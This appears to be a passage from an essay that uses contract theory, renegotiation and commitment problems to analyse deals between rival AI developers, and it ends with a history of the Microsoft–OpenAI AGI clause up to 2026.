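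In Hart's example, bargaining fails when the entrepreneur would have to pay, because the entrepreneur has no money. When stopping would save $200, the investor can offer an entrepreneur in control between $80 and $180 to stop. When stopping would save only $80, an investor in control would want at least $72 to continue. Continuing is worth up to $92 to the entrepreneur, who can't pay even the $72. AI companies are rich, but one of them could still be unable to pay if the other demanded compensation for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. It would also be hard to compensate a company with money for something it regards as a matter of principle.

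*An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment that shares its main title with Aghion and Bolton's paper, shows that their main result about contingent control requires an additional condition. In a related model, Yerramilli (2011) finds that the best arrangement either always gives the investor control or lets the manager keep it only after good results.

Rewarding good results with control also gives the manager a reason to pursue them. Hart points out that an entrepreneur who would lose control after a success has little reason to succeed, and might even waste money to make the accounts look worse. In the deal between Aster and Birch, Birch has a good reason to improve the methods because it gains control if they hold. But Aster has a reason not to help, because it gains control if they fail. If Aster's researchers are the ones most able to fix the methods, the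 deal should include a separate payment to Aster for doing so.

The companies could also change their incentives instead of moving control between them. In Hart's example, an entrepreneur with more than half of the project's income would stop when stopping saves $200 and continue when it saves $80, without anyone taking control away. But the investor might then not earn enough to recover the original investment. Birch could hold a large stake in Aster, so that it shared the cost of a bad decision to continue. This would work only if the disagreement was mainly about money.

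### Could a better contract fill the gaps?

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that unforeseen events need not matter as much as the theory of ownership implies. The companies in that theory's models can't describe the future, but they can calculate how much each contract will be worth to them. If they know that much, they can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

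*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) illustrates this with a research contract. Suppose Aster asks Birch to invent a safety method that nobody can describe yet, but that will be worth 100 to Aster if it works. Under the contract, Birch will eventually describe a method, and Aster can either buy it for 80 or refuse and pay nothing. The companies also agree not to make any later deal. Aster will buy a method that works, because 100 is more than 80, and refuse one that doesn't. A court can enforce this without understanding the method. The companies could choose any price up to 100, depending on how strongly they wanted to motivate Birch.

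The contract fails if the companies can ignore the ban. Aster can pretend that a good method is useless, refuse it, and then negotiate a new deal. If they split the value evenly, Aster pays 50 instead of 80. Birch expects this and works only as hard as it would for 50. A rule that Birch owns whatever it invents would have given it the same incentive without any other contract. Tirole shows that no contract could secure Birch more than half of the value in this situation, so ownership alone works as well as anything else if Birch needs the strongest possible incentive.

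The dispute is therefore partly about whether two parties can commit not to renegotiate, even when both would prefer a new deal. Tirole presents the two sides as a dialogue between imaginary economists. One argues that courts could enforce a ban on renegotiation to protect their reputation, much as they send people to prison even when this benefits nobody afterwards. The other replies that the parties could disguise the new deal through third parties or register it with another court. Maskin and Tirole also show that, under further assumptions, their result can survive renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse.

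Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, respond with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. The model builds on work by the economist Ilya Segal, who considered a buyer and a seller with many possible goods to trade. Only one will turn out to be worth trading, and the others will be either useless or needlessly expensive. If the parties can commit to their original contract, they can get the ideal result. But if they can renegotiate and the number of goods is large, even the best contract is barely better than none. AI developers may well be in this position if they have to choose among many possible safeguards, only one of which will suit the system they end up with.

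According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the debate was still unsettled in 2016. The Academy cites later work by Aghion and colleagues, who found that the elaborate contracts perform well only if the parties are extremely certain about what the others know. It also notes that nobody seems to use such contracts in practice.

Maskin and Tirole's argument seems especially weak for long agreements about advanced AI. It requires Aster and Birch to assign probabilities to their future payoffs, which is reasonable to expect for a new product but much less so for a system that could change what the companies are trying to achieve. Maskin and Tirole also assume that both sides start with the same beliefs, though they suspect that relaxing this assumption would make no difference.

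Even in theory, a contract of this kind can't uncover every fact that both sides know. It works by offering them choices that reveal what they want, so it can't reveal a fact that no longer affects what either wants. Suppose Birch skipped its safety checks during a training run two years ago, and nothing went wrong. Both companies know this, but it doesn't affect what either would now pay for any safeguard. For the contract to penalise Birch, Aster will need evidence it can show a court.

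Hart and Moore later tried a different explanation, in which the contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that a party that gets less than it thinks it deserves may work grudgingly, for instance by delivering lower quality than it could. Laboratory experiments by Hart and others have found such behaviour. A flexible contract lets the parties adapt to events better than a rigid one, but leaves more room for this resentment. An AI developer that feels cheated by the other might send its weaker researchers, or answer questions about safety as briefly as the contract allows.

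### What investors put in their contracts

The venture capital contracts mentioned earlier provide some of the best evidence on how people divide control when they can't foresee everything. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) studied 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. Almost 73% of the contracts made something depend on later events, including the common rule that founders lose some of their shares if they leave. Excluding that rule, the figure is about 53%.

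Voting control could change hands in 18% of the investments, and in 25% of first investments. The investors could gain control of the board if the company did badly in 18% of investments, which may include some of the same ones. In one contract, the investors gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a set level. In another, they gained a majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. In about 95% of the contracts, the investors also lost their special rights if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, typically at least three times the price they had paid.

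The triggers were usually easy to verify. Clauses that changed control of the board nearly always depended on a missed dividend or a failure to buy back the investors' shares. Board rights depended on financial results in only 0.5% of the investments, and voting rights in 5.6%. Contracts in volatile, research-heavy industries also seemed to rely less on explicit performance targets and more on founders earning their shares gradually by staying, which leaves the board to judge whether a founder is doing well enough to stay. This is discouraging for a contract that would transfer control of an AI system according to whether its safety methods "work".

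The boards suggest another way to handle unforeseen decisions. In 61% of the investments, neither the founders nor the investors had a board majority, so each side often needed the votes of outside directors both had agreed on. These directors don't have to know in advance what they will be deciding. Unlike the outside owner in Hart and Moore's model, they can't lock both sides out of the business by themselves.

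Kaplan and Strömberg obtained their contracts from firms they knew, which may have been better than average. They had only 59% of the financing rounds that the companies completed. They also described the contracts' terms but didn't test whether contingent control made the companies more successful. Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng discuss the later rise of "founder-friendly" deals, which put less emphasis on governance, and cite the failures of WeWork and Theranos as reasons for concern. Founders in a strong bargaining position can apparently persuade investors to accept much less control, and a leading AI developer might do the same with a weaker partner.

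### Earn-outs

An earn-out makes part of the price of a company depend on how well the company does after the sale. It closely resembles the bet between Aster and Birch, since it lets an optimistic seller and a sceptical buyer agree without settling who is right. According to S&P Global (2025), private equity and venture capital funds had agreed sales with earn-outs worth more than $51 billion in 2025 by early November, already more than in any full year since at least 2018.

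Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum. SRS Acquiom's *2026 M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* uses the adviser's own data on sales of private companies outside the life sciences. Buyers paid something in 59% of those deals, but only 21% of the maximum amount. In the life sciences, BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports that buyers had paid $9 billion of a possible $95.1 billion across 342 deals.

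These figures don't show that most earn-outs failed. The maximum is what a buyer pays if the company meets every target, which nobody expects. Many payments also weren't due yet. Wallen (2025), in *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement*, notes that only 242 of the 342 life sciences deals had a milestone due by mid-2025. The low payments could be due to optimistic sellers, bad luck or buyers who didn't try hard, and we can't tell which from the totals.

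The buyer's effort matters because, once the sale is complete, the buyer runs the company and can influence whether it meets the targets. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* describes a case against the drug company Alexion, which had ended a programme that could have earned the sellers $800 million. The court found that Alexion had broken its promise to use "commercially reasonable efforts". In 2025 it set damages by multiplying each possible payment by the probability that it would have come due. Under this approach, a 40% chance of a $100 million payment would be worth $40 million.

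Birch could cause Aster the same trouble if it runs the joint project before the test. It could postpone the test or assign too few staff to it, then claim that this was an ordinary business decision. A promise to make reasonable efforts would help, although its value depends on how courts interpret such vague terms. Probability-weighted damages would be less useful, because a court can order Birch to pay 40% of the value of a lost milestone but can't easily give Aster 40% of a lost chance to stop a dangerous system.

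The lawyer Kimberly Petillo-Décossard told S&P Global that earn-outs can delay disagreements over price but rarely resolve them, and "tend to get very ugly down the road". Aster and Birch should probably expect similar conflict, since both will have reason to dispute any fact that determines who gets control.

### Writing a contract or joining forces

If a contract can't cover enough, the companies could build one system together and leave later decisions to whoever runs the project. The advantage over a contract with a trigger is that managers can act on evidence they couldn't prove in court. In the example where Aster would always stop and Birch would always continue, suppose the best verifiable test is right 70% of the time. A contract that relies on it is worth 7.6. If engineers who work with the system every day can judge correctly 90% of the time, a manager who listens to them and cares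 about both companies equally can raise the value to 9.2.

The second condition is the difficult one. If Birch's executives end up running the joint project and still want to continue whatever happens, the value falls to 5, and Aster would have done better with the contract. Companies that join forces still have to decide who has residual control, but they do so when they choose the board instead of when the test result arrives. Merging their shares would give their owners a common financial interest, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement over how much risk is morally acceptable.

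In the Center on Long-Term Risk's article, Torges considers the alternative of keeping the systems separate but compatible, so that they don't fail catastrophically when they bargain with each other. For example, developers could train their systems with common instructions for how to negotiate, or agree on a procedure for resolving high-stakes disputes between them.

Torges expects an agreement to build compatible systems to take less effort than a joint project. The developers already know each other, so finding partners takes little effort in either case, and either approach could involve long negotiations. But a joint project also requires two organisations to merge their teams and management, while a compatibility agreement should need little enforcement. If incompatible systems would harm both developers, neither gains by abandoning the standard once both have adopted it. Torges doubts,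 however, that the difference in effort would decide the matter for a few private developers who fully appreciated the stakes.

Agreeing on a standard can still be difficult, because each developer may prefer a different one. If they release new versions every few months, each may hold out for its favourite, hoping the other will give in next time. Compatibility also solves a narrower problem than Aster and Birch's disagreement over whether to continue development at all. A shared standard for negotiations gives neither of them a reason to stop.

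Judging from past cases, a joint project is more likely if each side has something the other needs. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project because it couldn't build a bomb quickly on its own, and the United States wanted British scientific help. NASA brought other countries into the International Space Station partly for money, and approached Russia for its unique experience with space stations. Torges suggests that two AI developers might merge their projects if each employed some of the specialists needed to build a powerful system, although competition law could prevent it.

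Once the teams have worked together, it is hard to separate what they know. This helps hold the project together while both sides want it, because leaving means losing access to people and equipment. But if the project breaks up, Birch, which may have entered as the clear leader, could face a rival that has learned most of its methods. The race would then resume, more dangerously, between two companies that know they are nearly level.

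## Why a deal may be rewritten or abandoned once the facts are known

Suppose the safety methods have failed the test and nobody disputes the result. Under the contract, Aster takes full control of the joint system and Birch gets nothing. The companies could still renegotiate if both consent to a new contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done. Or Birch could breach the contract by refusing to hand over control.

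The law treats breach and renegotiation very differently. A breach gives the other side grounds to sue, but courts don't usually stop two parties from replacing a contract by mutual agreement, as Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. The difference is less clear in negotiations. If Birch threatens to leave with its staff and a copy of the model, Aster may agree to give Birch a quarter of the control. That is a renegotiation, even though Aster agreed only because it feared a breach.

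### How an improvement can spoil the original deal

A change that both companies want could still leave them worse off if they expect it from the start. Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier if the teacher cancelled the test. But pupils who expect the cancellation won't study on Monday.

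The bet between Aster and Birch has the same weakness. Suppose new evidence just before the test leads both companies to put the chance of failure at 50%. Both would then prefer an even split and agree to cancel the bet. But the bet also gave Birch a reason to improve the methods. If Birch expects to end up with an even split, it will get 20 whether the methods hold or fail, so months of extra work on them will gain it no additional control.

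*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows how the chance to renegotiate can weaken a contract's incentives. In its model, an employer and a worker can renegotiate after the worker has chosen how hard to work, but before anyone sees the results. The worker dislikes risk and would accept a slightly lower fixed wage in place of an uncertain bonus, so the employer offers one. A worker who expects this offer has no reason to work hard, so no contract can make hard work certain. Under the best contract, the worker sometimes works hard and sometimes doesn't, and chooses between safe and risky pay. Because the employer can't be sure how hard the worker tried, it is harder for them to agree on a fair fixed wage.

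Insurance can fail in a similar way. In Dewatripont and Maskin's main model, an insurer can see how many people a firm employs but not how profitable it is. The contract therefore requires a firm that claims to be in trouble to employ fewer people than would be efficient, which a healthy firm would find too costly to imitate. Once the firm has cut jobs in the first year, the insurer knows the trouble is real, and both would gain by dropping the requirement for the second year. But a healthy firm that expects this may claim to be in trouble too, accepting one year of job cuts to collect the payout.

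Suppose Aster promises to pay Birch 10 if Birch's model turns out to be unsafe to sell. To claim the money, Birch has to keep the model idle for a year. Each half-year costs Birch 3 if the model is unsafe and 6 if it is safe. Birch therefore gains 4 from an honest claim and loses 2 from a false one. But if Birch expects Aster to waive the second half-year, it also expects to gain 4 from a false claim.

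The threat of punishment also deters less when the person threatened expects to be forgiven. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2017) considers a manager who can only partly monitor a worker. The manager could threaten to end all cooperation after catching the worker slacking, but the worker won't believe the threat because both would then gain by starting again. Suppose effort costs the worker 0.25 and is worth 1 to the manager, each period matters three quarters as much as the one before, and the two have equal bargaining power. Monitoring would need to catch slacking only 11% of the time if they could commit to ending cooperation for good, but 53% of the time if they always renegotiate.

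Aster and Birch may still have reason to allow some changes. Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that renegotiation can only do harm applies to complete contracts, because the parties could have written any useful change into the original. When a contract has gaps, renegotiation also lets the parties fill them.

### Contracts that survive renegotiation

Aster and Birch could discourage changes to the contract by promising to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever rewrite it. However, Dewatripont and Maskin note that the developers could bribe the outsider to release them from this promise, and would want to whenever the contract required something wasteful. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market might develop for outsiders with a reputation for refusing bribes.

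Companies can't renegotiate a decision that nobody can reverse. If Birch has to dismantle a data centre instead of switching it off, Aster can't later waive the second half of the closure. But the companies also can't undo the decision if it turns out to be a mistake.

AI developers might do better by observing less. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the insurer offers new terms because it learns from the first year's job cuts that the firm is in trouble. Under some conditions, the parties do better if the insurer can't see those cuts. AI developers would find this hard to apply because they need inspections to catch cheating. They might have an outside inspector report only breaches and withhold the detailed results until the deal is complete.

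A contract can include a procedure for revising the price to deal with events its terms don't cover. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) concludes that the parties' freedom to scrap the contract and negotiate another severely limits what this procedure can do. The earlier research contract has this weakness, because Aster could refuse a good safety method and then bargain for a lower price.

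Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, are more optimistic. They show that a buyer and a seller can typically invest the right amount and share risk well if their original contract controls how they will renegotiate. The contract has to fix what happens if the talks fail and give one side all the bargaining power. It can do the first with a clause that lets a court order the parties to carry out the original terms. It can do the second by making delay costly for one side, for example by holding that side's deposit and returning it without interest. If Birch loses money every week that the talks continue, it will settle for little more than the original terms offered.

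Miller and colleagues find that harsh terms can be useful even if they never take effect. In their example, the best contract requires light monitoring in the current period and intense monitoring in every later one. At the start of each period, the manager and the worker renegotiate and replace the intense monitoring with light monitoring for that period. The strict terms would apply if the talks failed, so the next agreement can be used to reward or punish the worker more strongly. Miller and colleagues think this may explain why many organisations have strict attendance rules but rarely enforce them.

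Aster and Birch could copy this by agreeing that Aster's inspectors will move into Birch's data centres next quarter, and then postponing the move each quarter as long as things go well. But the threat works only if a court or another outside body could put the inspectors there.

### Promises from a company that is pulling ahead

Without such a body, a promise may fail even though both sides want to make it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement would usually suit both better. One of his two answers is that each state has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a settlement that both prefer.

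In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that the second answer explains cases that the first can't, and that commitment fails when power shifts far and fast. A side that is weak now but about to become strong has to promise its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting today. Once it is strong, it can safely give less. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if the weaker side is honest. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know that it would soon be worthless.

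The same logic applies to a developer that is about to pull ahead. Suppose the market for advanced AI is worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. Two developers, Aster and Birch, could share it or fight for it with lawsuits, poached staff and rushed releases. A fight would destroy a fifth of the value and leave the rest to the winner. If each company would win half the time today, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 to Aster, less than the 500 it would get from an even split.

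Now suppose both know that from next year Birch would win 90% of the time. Fighting then would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 × 900 = 72 to Aster, so Birch would have no reason to leave Aster more than that. Even if Birch gave up all of this year's 100, Aster would get 172 in total, less than it would get by fighting now. If Birch's chance rose only to 55%, Aster could expect 324 later, or 424 in total, and would prefer peace. Aster would fight now if Birch's chance were going to rise above about 58%.

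Better information doesn't solve this problem and can even cause the fight. Powell describes how Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure of Hitler's aims and offered larger and larger concessions. Once it became more confident about those aims, it concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him and so went to war. In the example above, Aster and Birch agree on every number, so Aster would learn from the inspections described earlier only how little it could expect next year.

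Powell also replies to the earlier objection that nobody can divide a prize such as ruling the world. Even if the prize is indivisible, both sides would prefer some agreements, such as drawing lots, to a damaging fight. But the loser of the draw may then fight anyway. A safety test that gives one company full control has the same problem.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation doesn't specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. For Aster, breaking up a joint project early only makes sense if it slows Birch down or secures something Birch can't take back later. If Birch would pull ahead just as quickly on its own, Aster gains little by leaving and might as well accept what it can get.

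*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and considers commitment problems the more important of the two sources of risk. Companies can enforce agreements more easily than states because they can sue each other, at least until one becomes too powerful for a court judgment to constrain it. Retaliation, or AI systems built to carry out the terms, might also make a promise believable.

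### What the loser can take by leaving

The original bet assumed that the losing company would accept having no control. Suppose instead that the loser can walk away with its staff and a copy of the model, which is worth 10 to it, and that the winner needs the loser to stay. If a quarter of the control is also worth 10, the winner has to give the loser at least a quarter. The winner keeps three quarters, worth 25. Each company thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, so it now values the deal at 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 instead of 27.

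| Value of walking away | Share the loser keeps | Value to the winner | What each company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 | 27 |
| 10 | A quarter | 25 | 23.5 |
| 20 | Half | 20 | 20 |

If walking away is worth 20, only the even split will hold, and the companies lose the whole gain from the bet. Before the test, both companies would therefore benefit from making it harder to leave. For example, they could keep the only copy of the model in a data centre that neither can enter alone. If this reduced the value of walking away from 10 to 0, each would gain 3.5.

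The two companies may not be equally able to leave. If the methods fail, a copy of the model may be worthless to Birch, which would have no safe way to run it. If the methods hold, Aster can use them too and might still get 10 by leaving. Aster would expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 from the deal, while Birch would expect 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Both still expect more than they would from an even split, but Birch has a reason to ask for something in return.

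When companies race after agreeing that the winner will share control, the winner has a reason to break the deal. An even split would reduce its payoff from 30 to 20. If the penalty for breaking the promise is only 5, the winner will hand over no more than a quarter of the control, which leaves it with 25 and gives the loser 10. Each company then expects 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5 before the race, compared with 15 without a deal and 20 if the winner shares evenly. So even a weak penalty can preserve half of the gain from the deal. But a company with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore any penalty, and the gain would then disappear.

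### Why good agreements end

An agreement can collapse just because the parties learn which of them it favours, even if power hasn't shifted. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models this with two parties, either of which can leave at any time without penalty. While both stay, the favoured party receives occasional rewards, such as favourable rulings in disputes, and the other receives none. Neither knows at the start which of them is favoured. If either leaves, both go back to a safe but modest income.

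Suppose Aster and Birch sign such an agreement and appoint a panel to settle disputes. The panel will favour one company, which will win a ruling worth 10 every two years on average, or 5 a year. Either company could earn 1 a year outside the agreement. A company that thinks it has a probability p of being favoured expects 5p a year, so it stays only if p is at least 20%. At even odds, both expect 2.5 a year and are willing to sign.

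The company that loses the first ruling then knows that it will never win, so it leaves. This ends an efficient agreement, which would still have produced a total of 5 a year, compared with 2 without it. In the model, every agreement that starts eventually ends this way, and some never start because one party is already too pessimistic.

The model leaves out side payments, which could save this agreement. The winner could pay the loser 2 a year to stay and still have 3. It would have reason to keep paying, because it would have only 1 if the loser quit. Powell's rising state is different because it no longer needs its rival's cooperation. How long a deal between developers lasts may therefore depend on whether the winner still needs something the loser has, such as specialist staff or computing power.

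Bowen and colleagues' examples come from trade. The World Trade Organization set up an appeals body in 1995, but its rules were vague about when countries could use certain protective tariffs. The body ruled against the United States and came to treat its early judgment as a precedent. The United States disabled it in 2019, complaining of "judicial overreach". In 2023, the United States also lost a major case over how to calculate the regional content of cars under its newer agreement with Mexico and Canada, which it had hailed as a success. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because governments have many other reasons to turn against a trade agreement.

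Vague terms and slow rulings can prolong an agreement because they delay when a party learns that it has lost. In the simplest version of the model, in which both parties would win rulings equally often if favoured, instant rulings suit the parties best because they collect the reward sooner. The delay benefits outsiders, such as consumers who pay lower prices while a trade agreement lasts. If outsiders' interests count for enough, the best rulings are as slow as possible without deterring the parties from signing. For Aster and Birch, that means one ruling every five years on average, because with slower rulings each would expect less than the 1 a year it could earn outside the agreement.

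If one party would win rulings more often than the other when favoured, the absence of rulings is also evidence about which party is favoured. Suppose Aster would win six rulings a decade if it were the favoured company, and Birch would win four. Each year without a ruling then makes it slightly more likely that Birch is favoured, and after about eight years without one, Aster would leave. Because the agreement is likely to end sooner, Birch is willing to try it at slightly worse odds. Bowen and colleagues find that a small difference in these rates can make an agreement more valuable overall, depending on the parties' initial beliefs.

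The public would probably benefit from a lasting safety agreement between AI developers. The case for slow rulings therefore supports a delay, but only in revealing which company has won. Delaying a test of whether the safety methods work would leave people exposed to a system that might be dangerous. In the bet between Aster and Birch, the same test reveals both the winner and whether the methods work, so the companies can't delay one finding without the other. If they agreed to share control evenly whatever the result, they could test immediately.

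### Review dates, expiry dates and exits

States have long made agreements without knowing whom they will favour. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, finds that treaties often have a fixed term, and argues that this can make a commitment more credible. Koremenos also finds that withdrawal clauses, which some scholars dismiss as boilerplate, vary systematically in how much notice they require and how soon a state can use them. Even vague wording seems to be deliberate. Because uncertainty is a major reason states break promises, Koremenos reasons that treaties designed to accommodate it should be broken less often. This seems plausible, but states may also choose flexible terms for problems where cooperation is hardest, which would make it hard to measure how much those terms help.

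The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. It proposes that a deal on sharing power after AGI also be made in stages, the first of which might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. AI developers would need much shorter stages, since a company's position can change completely within a year or two.

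The main objection to an expiry date is that the next deal will reflect who is stronger when the first one ends. Forethought's model of the United States and China can show how much this matters. At even odds, a permanent even split gives each country 5,000 units. Suppose instead that the deal expires before either has won, when one country has a 90% chance of winning, and they sign a new deal that divides the surplus evenly. The leader then gets 6,989 units and the other gets 3,011. If each country was equally likely to become the leader, this prospect was worth about 4,590 guaranteed units to each at the start, only about 8% less than the permanent split. But if the leader's chance has reached 99% when the deal expires, the new split is about 9,560 to 440, and the prospect was worth only about 2,050 guaranteed units.

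These figures leave out the effort and risk of competing for position. A country that raises its chance from 50% to 90% before the deal expires gains almost 2,000 units at its rival's expense. Each country therefore has a reason to put more effort into the race as the date approaches, and much of that effort cancels out. If they cut corners on safety to get ahead, they bring back the danger that the first deal was supposed to remove.

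A review date avoids much of this problem if the old terms stay in force until both sides agree to change them. The leader then can't use its lead to impose worse terms, so there is less reason to race for a lead. Dewatripont and colleagues recommend this kind of fallback, which works only if someone can hold the leader to the old terms. If nobody can, short stages can help, provided the balance of power shifts only a little in each. In the example of the market worth 1,000, Birch could keep the peace by compensating Aster if its chance of winning rose to 55%, but not if it jumped to 90%.

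Escape clauses offer a more limited way out. Aster and Birch might let either company suspend its promises for three months if a third developer overtook them both. Without such a clause, a company that had been overtaken might break the agreement altogether. An outsider should be able to check whether the condition has been met, or each company will be tempted to declare an emergency whenever the terms become inconvenient. A right to withdraw completely is riskier, and the other side's protection depends on the notice period. Six months' notice would be of little use to Aster if Birch needed only six months to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

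## The Microsoft and OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). They changed the condition at least twice and dropped it in April 2026. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, but the possibility that it would affected negotiations over tens of billions of dollars.

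The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The companies haven't published the later contracts in full, so outsiders know them mainly from short announcements and press reports.

| Version | Condition | Who decided | What AGI would have ended |
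|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI, in words close to OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to earn about $100 billion for investors | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft had approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | AGI, under an unpublished definition | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
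| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it needed money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building products. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" (*How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, 2019).

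The clause was meant to stop one company from exploiting or abusing a technology that could change the world. OpenAI capped investors' profits for a similar reason. Its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Microsoft had its own cap, which OpenAI didn't disclose.

The contract took its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, the Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is clear enough for a statement of principles but leaves many questions unresolved in a contract. If a system did better than people in jobs that account for 55% of wages but only 40% of working hours, a court would have to decide whether to measure "most" by wages or by hours. It would also have to decide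 whether a system outperforms a person if it does better work at ten times the cost.

OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI. A declaration could have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself or look for a better deal elsewhere. Microsoft couldn't veto a declaration, but it supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, so a board that declared AGI on weak evidence risked losing both. Brockman said that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it hadn't taken. Microsoft could therefore have had a vote on a declaration, even though it had the most to lose from one.

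Microsoft probably didn't think it was giving up much. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, "everyone laughed at" the clause at the time. If OpenAI thought AGI was much more likely than Microsoft did, the clause resembled the bet between Aster and Birch.

The vague definition also gave an outsider grounds to sue. In 2024, Musk asked a court to decide whether GPT-4 and later models were already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence (HackerNoon, *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*). His complaint, which HackerNoon also reproduces, quoted OpenAI's statement that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

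### Measuring AGI in profits

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report of this test by the news site The Information, which relied on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

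The Decoder's later account, also based on The Information's reporting, calls the new condition "sufficient AGI" and puts Microsoft's share of the profits at $92 billion. It adds that the system only had to be capable of earning the money, not to have earned it, and that Microsoft had to approve the method OpenAI's board used to judge whether it was.

The ability to make profits is hard to verify, because a company's accounts show only the profits it has already made and future profits have to be forecast. One analyst might expect a new model to earn $150 billion over its lifetime and another $30 billion, because they disagree about prices, rivals and how quickly customers will adopt it. Microsoft insisted on approving the method, which gave it a way to block a declaration without having to prove in court that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI accepted this as part of a deal that brought it ten times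 as much money as the first investment.

A test based on profits already earned would have protected Microsoft even better, at least for several years. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. It also cites a source who said Microsoft would receive whatever technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That claim is hard to reconcile with a clause that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access, and the 2023 contract isn't available to check.

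By 2024 the two companies were competing for customers. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* pointed out that OpenAI could use the clause to leave the contract or demand better terms, because its board had the power to declare AGI. That year, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy $10 billion of computing power from Oracle and lowered its own prices. But Microsoft might have done both without the clause, since it couldn't supply all the computing power OpenAI wanted and had a lot to gain from OpenAI's growth.

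### The 2025 negotiations

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm so that it could raise more money and eventually sell shares to the public, but it needed Microsoft's consent. Half of a planned $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Microsoft wanted to delete the AGI clause and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030, when the contract was due to expire, and it needed OpenAI's consent for both.

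According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld its approval and OpenAI refused to give up the clause. OpenAI also wanted to reduce the 20% of its revenue that it was paying Microsoft. The contract reportedly barred Microsoft from building AGI itself until 2030, so Microsoft couldn't build a replacement if OpenAI cut it off. The companies considered replacing AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold and postponed the problem without making the trigger easier to verify.

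Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed in public about how close AGI was. Futurism reported that Altman believed OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare it, while Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it. Nadella suggested judging instead by whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year. Both men had an interest in the answer, because OpenAI's threat to declare AGI was more convincing if people thought AGI was near, while Microsoft could more easily contest a declaration if people thought it was far away.

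Microsoft was probably in the stronger position. If the talks failed, it would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights under the old contract, while OpenAI would lose some of its new funding. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was threatening to let the talks stall. OpenAI could have responded by declaring AGI, but Microsoft would almost certainly have disputed this, and few investors would want to buy into a company whose main asset was the subject of a lawsuit. Threatening to declare AGI was therefore more useful to OpenAI than declaring it would have been. The accounts of the talks come mostly from anonymous sources, who may have had reasons to describe one side as stubborn.

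### What the expert panel could decide

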